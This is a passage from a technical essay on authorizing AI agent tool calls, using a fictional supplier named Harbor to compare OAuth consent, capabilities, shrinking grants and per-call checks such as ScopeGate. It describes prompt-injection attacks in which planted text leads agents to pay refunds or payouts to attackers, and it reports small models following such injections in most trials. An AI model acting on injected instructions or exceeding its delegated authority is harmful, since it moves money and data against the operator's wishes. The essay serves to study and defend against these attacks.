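The file store asked for consent only once, for the proxy as a whole. It couldn't distinguish Dana's agent from the attacker's program because both used the same client identity. Only the proxy could tell them apart. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the proxy to keep a list of the agents each user has approved and check it before sending a user to the other service. Its consent page must show the agent's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the reply. Cloudflare, which supplies software for building such servers, gives developers the same instruction about the consent page.

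An audience check would not have helped, because the attacker's token really was issued for the proxy. Equally, an operator who fixes this flaw has done nothing about an agent that answers callers with its own data access:

| | The proxy | Harbor's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose access the deputy uses | The user's | Harbor's |
| Who loses | The user | Harbor or its other customers |
| When it goes wrong | While a new program connects | On any request after that |
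| Does it involve a language model? | No | Yes |
| Missing check | Has this user approved this program? | May this caller have this done? |

In both cases, several parties reach the final system under one identity. The file store receives the proxy's client identity for every agent, and Harbor's database identifies every customer by the same service account. Consent is the remedy for the proxy, but it would not help Harbor, because Alder's agent would approve its own request for a competitor's price.

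### When the caller belongs to another company

Harbor's authorization server could easily verify Alder's token because the server had issued it. Verifying the identity of Alder's purchasing manager is harder because he logs in through Alder's identity provider, the system where Alder keeps its employees' accounts, and Harbor has no access to that system. The token exchange standard allows a server to accept tokens from other issuers, but leaves each operator to decide which issuers to trust and for what.

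The software also needs an identity. Under ordinary OAuth, a program gets a separate client identity from each authorization server where somebody has registered it. GitHub, for example, doesn't recognize a client identity issued by Google (Hardt, 2026, *AAuth Protocol*). Registering programs one by one worked when a developer connected a few services before launch, but Hardt argues that it doesn't suit agents, which find the services they need while they are working. If each of Harbor's 400 customers used such agents to buy from 20 suppliers, that would take 8,000 registrations.

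The Model Context Protocol gives a client three ways to get an identity. The parties can register it in advance, the client can register itself automatically, or the client can use a Client ID Metadata Document. The proxy attack exploits the open, automatic registration, which the July release deprecated. A future version will remove it, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The metadata document replaces it, and Parecki and Smith (2026) are drafting that method as an OAuth standard in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*. The client uses a web address as its identity and publishes its name and reply addresses there, so an authorization server that has never dealt with the client can look them up.

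With this method, if each of those 400 customers had its own agent, each would publish one document. But a document shows only that the client is connected to a web domain. Harbor still has to know that the domain belongs to Alder and not to somebody who registered a similar name. The Model Context Protocol permits authorization servers to apply trust policies by domain, so Harbor could record Alder's domain once, when it opens the account. If Alder rents its purchasing agent from a vendor, though, the domain will probably be the vendor's, and the document will identify the product but not Alder.

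Harbor could identify both the company and the person by trusting Alder's identity provider directly. The Model Context Protocol has an extension for this, which its *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) declared stable in June. Atlassian describes the underlying mechanism as a signed statement that the identity provider addresses to one authorization server, which still controls the access tokens. In Anthropic's instructions for companies that connect their products to Claude, each customer's workspace trusts one issuer. The receiving server checks that the statement comes from the issuer registered for that customer and verifies the signature before it returns an access token.

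At Harbor, the entry for Alder would name Alder's identity provider. If Harbor instead accepted statements about any customer from any registered issuer, a competitor's identity provider could vouch for "Alder's purchasing manager". With the entry in place, Harbor gets evidence of which employee is behind a request, which it lacked in the previous section. Alder can also remove a dismissed clerk from its own system, and Harbor will then get no new statements about him, although tokens Harbor has already issued keep working until they expire. Harbor has to set up an issuer for each customer that wants this, and the arrangement doesn't help with strangers or with customers too small to run an identity provider.

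Hardt's draft tries to remove the prior arrangement altogether. Each agent signs every request with its own key, which other parties can verify through published information, so a stolen token is useless without the key. In the simplest of the draft's four modes, the service verifies the signature and decides what that agent may do. In another, a "person server" confirms who the user is and what they have agreed to, and the service accepts this confirmation from whichever person server the agent names.

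Because that last arrangement needs no contract between the two sides, Harbor must decide for itself whether a person server that calls someone Alder's purchasing manager speaks for Alder. The draft handles part of this by treating the same user name from two person servers as two different people, so one server can't take over an account that another established. To link the name to Alder's 30 orders, though, Harbor needs evidence from Alder. The registration step is now smaller and more secure, but a business that grants access to private records still needs some registration.

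Even when both sides trust each other, they still lack a settled way to write down the delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards supply useful parts, including the `act` field, but don't consistently describe the acting party across different kinds of token or mark what kind of party it is. Alder's software and Harbor's could therefore both follow the standards and still misread each other's tokens. His proposal, like Hardt's, is an individual draft that may change or lapse.

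### What *Delegation Without Trust* measured

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines how much of this agent software already does, covering three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol's July rules. Its standard is demanding but sensible. An agent must not be able to exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The paper derives eight requirements from this standard, including a verifiable chain back to a person, permissions that can only shrink at each handover, and decisions made outside the model.

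By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight. The protocol fully met one, the use of short-lived tokens, and partly met some others. Its audience checks keep a token for one server from working at another, but it doesn't narrow permissions at each handover or record a chain of delegation between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine existing standards with the list, and none covered all of it. Token exchange provides the chain back to a person but only partly ensures that permissions shrink, which fits the gap with earlier actors described above.

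The evidence for these findings varies in strength. The researchers ran LangGraph, with a scripted program in place of the model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. Their two tables give conflicting results for the protocol on three of the eight requirements (key rotation, revocation and audit records). The main finding, that the frameworks leave access control to the developer, is plausible, and none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

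Many operators also appear not to follow the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol. Over 40 percent offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that Zhou's team tested had at least one authentication flaw. For an outside caller, a server with no authentication is worse than one that identifies only a service account, because it doesn't verify any identity.

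The researchers then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a new, narrower, short-lived token tied to the agent receiving it. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when one broad token was passed along unchanged, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. In a further test, as the researchers had expected, it accepted a stolen token from a thief who could also present the victim agent's identity.

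I would not rely on the ratio of 8,100 to 1.5 because, as the researchers acknowledge, it depends on how large an environment they chose to simulate.

More usefully, the sub-agent's reach with the broker depended on its task and didn't grow with the environment. Checking a token took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible next to a model's response time, though a real deployment would add network delays. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They have not released the broker's code, connected the broker to any of the frameworks, or tested it with a live model.

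Their confused deputy is also narrower than Harbor's. It is an agent hijacked by injected text, so the tests don't cover an honest agent that gets a plain request from a caller with no right to the answer. The broker would help in that case only if somebody had already limited the token to Alder's orders. They report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, but it is designed to block only actions outside the delegated task. If the haulier's note prompts a $300 refund on one of Alder's own orders, and the agent holds a token for refunds on Alder's orders, the broker will let the payment through.

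## Letting the caller supply the permission: capabilities

The tokens described so far identify the caller, and the system behind the agent looks up what that caller may do. Hardy's remedy removes this lookup by having the caller hand over a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The deputy uses that reference to access the resource.

In his version of the compiler, Tymshare gives the program one capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output supplies another for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes to each file through the capability for that file and never asks the operating system to open a file by name. The user can't make the compiler overwrite BILL just by naming it, because he would have to supply a capability for BILL and doesn't have one.

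Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage. He reports that their systems were usually smaller than comparable systems, because one mechanism replaced many special-purpose ones. He worked for the company that built the capability systems, so his account is not independent.

### The five requests as grants

Suppose Harbor gives Alder a signed grant for Alder's 30 orders when the two companies set up their agents. The grant lets the holder read each order and claim a refund of up to $500 on it, paid to the account on file. Alder's agent attaches the relevant part of the grant to every request. Harbor's agent no longer has a general service account, and its own references cover only offered operations, here the yes-or-no stock check.

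| Request from Alder's agent | Reference it needs | Can the agents carry it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Status of Alder's own order | Read access to that order, from Alder's grant | Yes |
| 2. Price another customer paid | Read access to the other customer's order | No, neither agent has one |
| 3. $480 refund to a new bank account | A refund reference with a choice of account | No, Alder's has no such field |
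| 4. $2,000 refund on Alder's own order | A refund reference with a higher limit | No, Alder's stops at $500 |
| 5. Whether a part is in stock | The stock check, from Harbor's agent | Yes |

Alder's agent can still send requests 2, 3 and 4, and the model may agree to them, but it has no reference that would let it carry them out. Request 2 fails because Alder was never given a reference to the other order. Requests 3 and 4 fail because Harbor wrote the account and the limit into the grant. An engineer who forgot the bank account in the earlier list of permissions could forget it here too, and the $480 would then go out.

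The tools must also accept references and refuse plain order numbers. Suppose the lookup tool takes an order number from the model, and the software then searches all the grants it holds for one that covers that order. With 50 customers connected, Alder could type a competitor's order number and the software would find the competitor's grant. Miller and colleagues warned against this mistake of trying every key until one works. They note that signed certificates make it easy, because a certificate contains the resource's name in readable text, so the name can be sent without the certificate. They think a deputy can still be safe if certificates arrive with the request and the program keeps track of what each one is for.

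Harbor's software can verify the grant, store it with the request, and give the model only a short label, such as "order A", that works only for that request. The model never receives the signed string, so a caller can't get it to repeat the string to somebody else.

### The dispute over access lists

Most systems use access lists instead. Each resource has a list of the accounts that may use it, and the system checks whether the requester's account is on it. Engineers have argued for decades about whether this can be enough.

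Miller and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural. A program has to name a resource before the system can check the access list, so the name and the permission necessarily come from different places. In Hardy's story, the name came from the user and the permission from Tymshare. This mismatch can't arise with capabilities, because holding the name always means holding the permission. Access lists also tend to cover whole user accounts, since keeping a list up to date for every running copy of a program would be impractical. That makes it hard to give one copy less authority than another.

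Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) makes the strongest claim, that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the information needed is lost as messages pass between parties. One of its examples is cross-site request forgery. A malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank, the browser automatically attaches the bank's login cookie, and the bank carries out a request that a stranger wrote. In a web-standards discussion that year, Close (2009) compared giving up access lists in such cases to moving from C to a memory-safe language, which removes a whole class of errors.

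Defenders of access lists don't generally deny Hardy's example. In the 2015 mailing-list exchange *Do capabilities work?*, Jerry Leichter objected that the paper by Miller and colleagues chose examples that suited capabilities and answered criticisms by extending the capability model. Access lists can be extended too; as he remembered it, the operating system VMS could combine a file's list with one attached to the running program, so that the decision depended on more than the user. Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple, accepted that the literature dealt with particular technical flaws but didn't think it settled how to design secure systems.

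Access lists are also easier to administer. Harbor's auditor can open one order, read who has access, and delete a name. With grants, she needs a record of every grant issued, and that record won't include copies that holders have passed on. Lecture slides from Purdue University say that capabilities can resolve the confused deputy but raise new problems, namely how users share files and whether programmers' and administrators' roles get mixed.

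Reviewers rejected two of the papers arguing for capabilities. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the Usenix Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, and the web page for *ACLs don't* links to the rejection of *ACLs don't*. The rejections show that the claims were contested, but not that they were wrong.

For Harbor, Close's claim is right about a list that tests only the immediate sender, which is the order agent. It is too strong once the token also names Alder, because the order database then has the information it needs to refuse request 2. The proof in *Proof-of-Continuity* shows only that the decision must use some fact about where the request came from, and a field in a token can supply that fact as well as a capability can.

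There is still a good argument that capabilities make programmers' mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer forgets to attach Alder's token, the query may still succeed under the service account. When the agent has no service account, forgetting to pass on Alder's reference makes the query fail, and somebody notices.

### What capabilities provably prevent

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They used a very small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's authority.

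Let E be a program with a gap where the attacker's commands go, and let H be the contents of memory at the start. The attacker wants to change certain locations. E is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every attacker command c whose run finishes with memory H′, each of those locations r meets at least one of two conditions:

- **No adversary control.** Replacing c with any other attacker command c′ that also lets the program finish leaves the same final value, H′(r), in r.
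- **Direct adversary write.** Some command, run alone from H with only the attacker's authority, also leaves the value H′(r) in r.

So an attack exists when the attacker can influence a location through the deputy and couldn't have produced the result alone. Capabilities stop the attack in which the user hands the compiler the name of a protected file. However, Rajani and colleagues give three small programs that fail the definition even with capabilities. Here is how each might look at Harbor:

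| What the attacker influences | An equivalent at Harbor |
| --- | --- |
| The value the deputy writes | The agent counts stock enquiries in a demand table, and Alder asks about one valve 1,000 times |
| Which of two writes the deputy performs | Alder says a parcel arrived damaged, and the agent marks the haulier at fault instead of the warehouse |
| A privileged reference left where the deputy expects the caller's | A staff refund reference remains in a shared slot, and the agent uses it with an amount Alder supplied |

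In all three cases the deputy already had the reference, so Alder didn't need to supply one.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the starting memory nor the deputy's own code contains a reference to a targeted location that the attacker couldn't write to. Such a deputy has no extra authority for an attacker to misuse, but they say the restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Harbor's agent would fail the condition if it held a refund reference that customers lack.

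They therefore let a programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning that it deliberately lets callers influence a protected location. The definition then covers only the parts of the program without endorsed code. Their compiler needs endorsement to write its bills, because a user legitimately affects the amount by submitting a longer program. Endorsed code is much like one of Harbor's offered operations, and the theorem likewise doesn't guarantee that whoever approved it chose sensible limits.

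This seems to contradict *Proof-of-Continuity*, which states that capabilities rule out the classical confused deputy entirely, but the two use different definitions. *Proof-of-Continuity* counts an action as a confused deputy attack only if the request specified the action's target, and Alder's 1,000 enquiries didn't specify the demand table. Rajani and colleagues count any influence over the result. Their definition also covers only writes, so it doesn't apply to request 2, where the harm is that Alder reads a price.

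The proposed alternative to capabilities is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted party that influenced it and blocks low-trust values from protected locations. If the tracking also covers influence through "if" statements and loops, it prevents all attacks for any program. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) points out that this guarantee applies within the proposal's formal language. The method also blocks some harmless programs, and it would be hard to use with a language model because any output may depend on any text the model has read. After one message from Alder, everything the agent writes would count as influenced by Alder.

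### Grants that can only shrink

A signed grant becomes more useful if each holder can pass on a smaller version. Macaroons, a kind of token developed for cloud services, do this with a function called HMAC, which turns a secret and a piece of text into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Harbor has a secret K and computes

T₀ = HMAC(K, grant number)

Tᵢ = HMAC(Tᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

The holder receives the text of the grant and its restrictions, but only the latest code. Any holder can add a restriction by computing the next code. Removing one would require the previous code, which can't be worked out from the latest one. Harbor can check the whole chain of codes because it knows K.

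This works even though Harbor has no record of what each Alder employee may do. Alder can give its clerk's agent a version of the grant that only allows reading order status, and keep refunds for the purchasing manager. Harbor checks the restriction without knowing about either person. But it must be able to interpret the restriction, and should refuse any request whose grant contains one it doesn't recognise.

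Narrowing also preserves the read-only limit when the order agent passes a task to the shipping agent. The order agent adds "delivery dates only" to the grant, so the shipping agent can't use that grant to change an address. But the shipping agent may also have its own credential for changing addresses, because Harbor's staff need it to have one. If it uses that credential while working on Alder's request, the narrowed grant won't prevent it from changing an address.

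*Proof-of-Continuity* addresses this gap. Let C₀ be the authority that comes with the original request and Cᵢ the authority at step i. A step is valid only if there is evidence that it continues the step before it and if

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so authority that one agent drops can't return later. The shipping agent's own credential isn't part of C₀ and is therefore unusable for Alder's task. The paper also proves that a system can't have all of the following: decisions that ignore where a request came from, agents with their own authority alongside the caller's, and safety from confused deputies. Since Harbor wants the last two, its delivery records have to check where each request came from.

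The paper does not explain how to produce the evidence. Its follow-up, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), adds a restriction on which executions may carry the original authority forward. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the intersection of the permissions along the whole chain and gives each capability its own time limit. A strict intersection would again block the stock question, so the stock tool still has to act on authority that Harbor grants it separately.

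### The *DelegateGuard* experiments

*DelegateGuard* applies shrinking grants to agents and measures the result. Each grant records its holder, its purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the operations and destinations it permits, how many delegations remain, and whether it has been revoked. When an agent delegates, the new grant must have fewer delegations remaining and can't exceed the old one in purpose, labels, operations or destinations. Software outside the model checks every action that moves data.

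The researchers built five office workflows, such as summarising a contract and reviewing code. They attacked each through three channels (tool output, shared memory and messages between agents), using each channel to try to send data outside, widen a grant and act after cancellation. They paired each of the 45 attacks with a harmless version of the task. The software blocked every attack and allowed every harmless task, though the researchers say any correct implementation would do the same, because every attack attempted something outside its grant.

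When two small open models then chose the actions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the software blocked every proposal. Those rates are probably a poor guide to the strongest current models, but the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In longer conversations with Qwen, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with it. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, whose proper output is a comment that outsiders can read.

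The most informative test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions that the agent legitimately had:

| Protection | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Tracking of labelled data | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| *DelegateGuard* | 3 | 0 |

The grants prevented leaks no better than a fixed list did, but they helped in two other tests of five attempts each. In one, a worker tried to act after its task had been cancelled. In the other, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten attempts, and *DelegateGuard* blocked them all.

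The remaining leaks follow from the design, because a check that ignores content must treat a harmless comment and a secret one alike if they have the same label, purpose and destination. The paper proves this for any permitted destination that outsiders can see. Harbor's agent always has such a destination because it replies to Alder.

The experimental results also depended heavily on the original grant. When it included one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. In the experiments, the person who starts the task is trusted and the attack comes from text the agents read. Harbor can't assume that Alder is trustworthy, so the starting grant has to come from Harbor's own rules, never from what Alder's agent says it needs.

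### When a language model holds the references

Hardy's compiler uses the right capability for each write because a programmer wrote that choice into its code. A language model chooses which capability to use after reading the caller's message, and a persuasive message can make it choose the wrong one. Capabilities were meant to tie each authority to its purpose, but in an agent that link depends partly on the model's choice.

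Capabilities still limit the damage. If the tools accept only references and the agent has no other access, a completely misled model can do only what the references in its session allow. With Alder's full grant, it can read 30 orders, pay at most $15,000 in refunds to Alder's own account, and answer stock questions, but it can't read a competitor's order.

The limit weakens if one session holds several customers' grants. The model can then answer Alder using a competitor's reference, even though each grant is narrow and genuine. Each caller therefore needs a separate session that contains no staff references.

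Alder can reduce the risk further by sending fewer permissions. If its agent attaches only a read reference for order 17, and the haulier's delivery note on that order contains a hidden instruction, Harbor's agent can't pay a refund or open Alder's other 29 orders. If the token only identified Alder, Harbor's agent could do both. However, Alder's agent is also a language model, and its developers may find it easier to attach the whole grant every time. Harbor can require a separate reference for each operation, though it would then refuse some careless but legitimate requests.

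Capabilities can't ensure that the model picks the right reference. If Alder's manager has authorised refunds on two damaged orders and the agent refunds a third, the payment is wrong even though the grant covers it.

### Revoking a grant

A capability can be taken back if it is granted through an intermediary, which is how Miller and colleagues answer critics who used to say that revocation was impossible. Harbor gives Alder a reference to a small forwarding program that passes requests on to the order, and Harbor keeps a switch for turning the program off. When Harbor turns it off, Alder's reference stops working, as does every copy or narrower version made from it. Alder can run its own forwarder for the clerk and switch it off on the day he leaves, without waiting for Harbor to update anything.

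*DelegateGuard* gets the same effect from a central table in which cancelling a grant also cancels everything derived from it. Either way, every use of a grant requires a table lookup or a running forwarder. A signed grant that Harbor can verify without a lookup is faster and keeps working during an outage, but it stays valid until it expires, even if cancelled. Harbor should probably do the lookup for refunds, while a status check could rely on a signed grant that lasts a few minutes. *Proof-of-Continuity* leaves open what should happen to work already under way, and revoking a grant cannot recover money that has already left the account.

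### Issuing grants to other companies

Harbor still has to identify Alder once, before it issues the grant. If an impostor passes that check, he receives a genuine capability, much as the attackers on Instagram received genuine reset links. Capabilities reduce how often identity must be checked, but the effects of each mistake may last longer.

Harbor could send a read reference with each order confirmation, which would make 12,000 references for its current orders. This also works for a one-time buyer without an account, since anyone holding the reference may ask about that order and no other. But a signed grant is easy to copy, and Alder can email one to anybody. In the object systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a reference only to a program it is already connected to. Harbor can bind the grant to a key that Alder's software holds, which stops casual copying. A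 narrower grant for a subcontractor then has to name the subcontractor's key.

### Replacing an existing account system

Hardy warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Few businesses could follow his advice to build on capabilities from the start. Harbor's order database already uses accounts and access lists, and replacing it to protect one agent would make little sense.

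Harbor could instead put a small program in front of the database that accepts grants and turns them into queries. Like the loading software described earlier, that program would be a deputy with access to all 12,000 orders, so it must take order numbers only from a verified grant.

The change provides no protection until Harbor removes the agent's old service account. During a gradual move, engineers will be tempted to keep that account for tools they haven't converted yet, and the model can use any of those tools to get around the grants. Refunds are a sensible place to start because Harbor can convert that one tool and withdraw its old credential on the same day.

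## Checking each action before it runs

Grants and tokens limit what Harbor's agent can reach, but a program still has to compare each tool call with those limits before the call takes effect. In this per-call check, ordinary code outside the model decides whether a particular tool call may run. The tool call is a good place for the check because it is where a request first changes from text into a function name and arguments that software can test.

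### Having a tool and being allowed one call

Tool exposure determines which tools the model can request. An operator usually sets this once, when building the agent or starting a session. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may run, given its arguments and caller, and the result can differ from one call to the next.

Exposure alone is too coarse for Harbor, because a proper $300 refund and requests 3 and 4 all use the same refund tool. The schema in the tool's description lists the arguments and their types, so the software around the model may reject a call that gives the amount as a word instead of a number. But a stranger's account number has the same form as the one on file, so a schema check accepts both.

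### What three frameworks check by default

Developers rarely write the software around the model from scratch. In June 2026, an independent researcher published an audit of three common starting points: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The researcher searched specific versions of their public source code for a step that, by default, checks whether each call is authorized with its actual argument values and refuses the call if the check fails.

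All three control which tools the model can use, but none authorizes argument values unless the developer adds a check. In the researcher's demonstration, LangChain's default code completed an unauthorized payout in a simulated payment system. A companion demonstration used LlamaIndex.

One person conducted this audit by reading public code, and also wrote the remedy described below. The audit doesn't cover the internals of Stripe's hosted server, and the researcher presents the results as places to strengthen the defaults, not as vulnerabilities. The finding is still plausible, because Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, and an industry survey cited in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) found that 27.2 percent of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorization and written their own.

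### ScopeGate stage by stage

The researcher's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that stands between the model and the tools. It takes each proposed call through five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy must cover this tool.
2. **Authorization.** The argument values must be permitted. For a payout, the destination has to be in a set of verified accounts.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must not exceed the limit.
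4. **Idempotency.** The call must carry a key that identifies this one payment, so that a repeated call doesn't pay twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that no rule allows.

The money stage is easy to get wrong because many programming languages have a special value called NaN, "not a number", and every ordinary size comparison with NaN is false. The rule "refuse if the amount is greater than 500" therefore lets NaN through, whereas "allow only if the amount is at most 500" stops it. ScopeGate refuses NaN at this stage.

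The researcher tested the program in several ways, always with simulated payments:

| Test | Tries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepared attempts to bypass the check | 48 | None got through |
| An attacking model that adapts to refusals | 40 | 29 unauthorized calls, all refused |
| Harmless requests | 10 | None refused |
| A payment agent running on Latam-GPT | 10 | 10 unauthorized payouts attempted, all refused |

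The 48 prepared attempts included misspelt tool names, values of the wrong type and payments with no key. Nine of the attacking model's other 11 tries were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

In another test, two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, read a message that looked like a routine update from a finance department. Both attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. Stronger models might do better, but ScopeGate refused the payouts because the attacker's account was not in the verified set, whether or not the model noticed anything wrong.

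These were small tests by the program's own author, so the program could still have a fair number of undiscovered failures despite having none in 48 tries. The researcher also says the program limits the effects of prompt injection but does not eliminate the problem.

### Adding the caller to the check

ScopeGate's published algorithm looks up the policy by tool. That suits an agent that works for one business and pays one set of suppliers, but Harbor's agent serves 400 customers, so a single policy for the refund tool would need a verified set containing all 400 customers' accounts. That policy would block refunds to unknown accounts, but it would not stop Alder from sending its refund to another customer's account or claiming a refund on a competitor's order.

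Harbor therefore has to look up the policy by the verified caller and the tool together. The caller's name must come from the token that Harbor's software checked, never from an argument in the call. Request 3 then goes as follows:

1. The software has verified that the caller is Alder, and Alder may use the refund tool, so the call passes the scope stage.
2. The order belongs to Alder, which is also fine. But the destination must be Alder's account on file, and the call contains a different one. The check refuses the payment.

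The later stages never run. The money stage would have found nothing wrong, since $480 is under the limit.

| Request from Alder's agent | Stage that decides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Status of Alder's own order | No stage objects | Runs |
| 2. Price another customer paid | Authorization: the order isn't Alder's | Refused |
| 3. $480 refund to a new bank account | Authorization: the account isn't on file | Refused |
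| 4. $2,000 refund on Alder's own order | Money ceiling: over $500 | Refused, or sent to a refund clerk |
| 5. Whether a part is in stock | No stage objects, since Harbor offers this | Runs |

The money stage also has to count what Harbor has already refunded on an order toward the limit. Otherwise, Alder's agent could split the $2,000 refund into four refunds of $500 on the same order. Each would be within the limit, and each would have its own key, so the idempotency stage would treat them as four separate payments.

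The question of whose limits apply also arises with other products. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed list of permitted operations and limits and compares every call with it. A refund policy, for example, tests the amount, the currency and a reason code. But the passport belongs to the agent, and Uchibeke's example allows payments of up to $5,000 each, so an agent with that passport could pay Alder's $2,000 unless the operator added a rule about the caller. Hexgate, a Python package that also checks each call, does look up the user's role, which here means a job or customer type. Alder and its competitors have the same role, so Harbor would still need the "own order" condition.

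Uchibeke, who works for the company behind the passport, invited attackers to talk an agent into forbidden actions for a $5,000 bounty. They succeeded 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that such a check holds up against persuasion, but weaker evidence about whether an operator will write the right policy. Harbor's engineer, for example, left out the bank account. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle, though a check with more lookups would take longer.

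### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

The check protects Harbor only if the model can't influence the facts it relies on. Relying on an argument such as `approved: true` is an obvious mistake, because the model writes it. Uchibeke's refund policy contains a subtler case. It refuses a refund whose reason code is not on a permitted list, but if the model supplies the code, a misled model can pick one that is. The refund then passes this rule even if the part wasn't broken.

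*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak private data through tool calls, describes a useful way to decide whether a call may run. The operator registers each tool in advance with a fixed destination and a list of permitted argument fields. The purpose comes from the active task, and each protected piece of data carries a record of its source. The model can't change the decision by writing its own destination or policy label.

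Harbor also has to protect data that the check reads indirectly. Suppose the agent has a tool for updating customers' contact details, and the record it updates includes the bank account. An attacker who fails with request 3 can first get the agent to change the account on file and then ask for a refund to it, and both calls will pass the check. Harbor has to prevent the agent from changing that field, or require stronger proof for changing the bank account than for a refund.

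The agent should not be able to edit the file that stores its policy either, because one misled call could then remove every limit on the calls that follow. Harbor can copy the policy into the model's instructions, which may help the model avoid requests that would be refused, but the check should read its own copy.

As with identity checks, every route to the tool must pass through the check. Uchibeke's check runs as a hook, a piece of code that the framework calls before each tool call, and he assumes that the framework always calls it. A second agent with its own connection to the refund service would skip the hook. Putting the check in front of the refund service avoids this. If the check can't load its policy, it should refuse the call.

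### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves open

Alder's agent might reach Harbor's through Agent2Agent, an open standard for messages between agents from different companies. Google contributed it, and version 1.0 appeared in March 2026. In the standard, the work one agent does for another is called a task, and each task has a number, a state and a history.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request and check access on every operation, so that a caller can list, read or cancel only the tasks it is entitled to see. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that knowing a task's number should not be enough to read it. If Harbor follows these rules, a competitor can't open Alder's refund task.

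The specification lets each agent decide what its callers may do, so these rules don't determine whether Harbor should pay the refund. It suggests considering factors such as the skill the caller wants and the actions within the task, but an agent that lets every authenticated caller claim any refund could still comply with the specification.

A message also has no field that names the operation the caller wants. Its fields hold identifiers, which side sent it, the content, references to other tasks and optional extra data. An agent publishes a description of itself, the Agent Card, which lists its skills and can state the permissions each one needs. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that the skill's name never appears in a request, so the receiving agent has to work out the operation from the text. AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for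 agents, has an interest in filling this gap.

Alder might send the message "please sort out order 17". Until Harbor's model turns that into a tool call, ordinary software has no operation to compare with Alder's permissions, so the check at the tool is necessary even if every message arrives with a valid token.

Engineers can also misread the field for the sender's side, which is "user" for anything the calling agent sends and "agent" for replies. The value only records the direction of the message, so Harbor shouldn't give Alder's agent the user role in its own model's ranking of roles because of it.

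### Letting the caller narrow its own request

AGNTCY proposes to use the optional extra data for the missing name. Alder's agent would attach a short declaration to its message, something like this:

```
{
  "skillId": "order-status",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "resources": ["order:17"]
}
```

Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and AGNTCY labels its own example as illustrative. But the rule it attaches to the idea is sound, and it is easy to state with the sets from earlier. Let D be the set of actions that the message declares. Harbor allows an action x only if

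x ∈ P(agent) ∩ (P(caller) ∪ O(caller)) ∩ D

This is rule C with one more condition. Because D is used only in an intersection, Alder can narrow what Harbor does on its behalf but can't expand it. If Alder's agent declares a $2,000 refund, Alder's permissions still stop at $500. If Harbor instead added D to Alder's permissions, it would be treating a claim as proof, and any caller could obtain any operation by declaring it.

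On the indirect route, a narrow declaration works like sending a single read reference from Alder's grant. If Alder declares only a read of order 17, the check blocks a refund requested in the haulier's delivery note, even though Alder's own permissions would allow it.

As with grants, a developer at Alder may find it easier to declare everything every time. And if an attacker has misled Alder's own agent, the declaration will contain whatever the attacker wanted. Agents that don't support the extension ignore it, so Harbor can adopt it and still serve callers that haven't.

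### Pausing a task to obtain authorization

Version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task when it needs permission for the next step. The agent moves the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs, and the calling agent then has to get it. If the calling agent is working for somebody else, it can pause its own task in the same way, so the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person who can decide.

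The permission should return directly to the agent that needs it because, as Ghumare explains, every agent in the chain can read a credential that passes through it. The specification allows agents to agree to send credentials through the chain, but recommends encrypting them and binding them to the agent that requested them.

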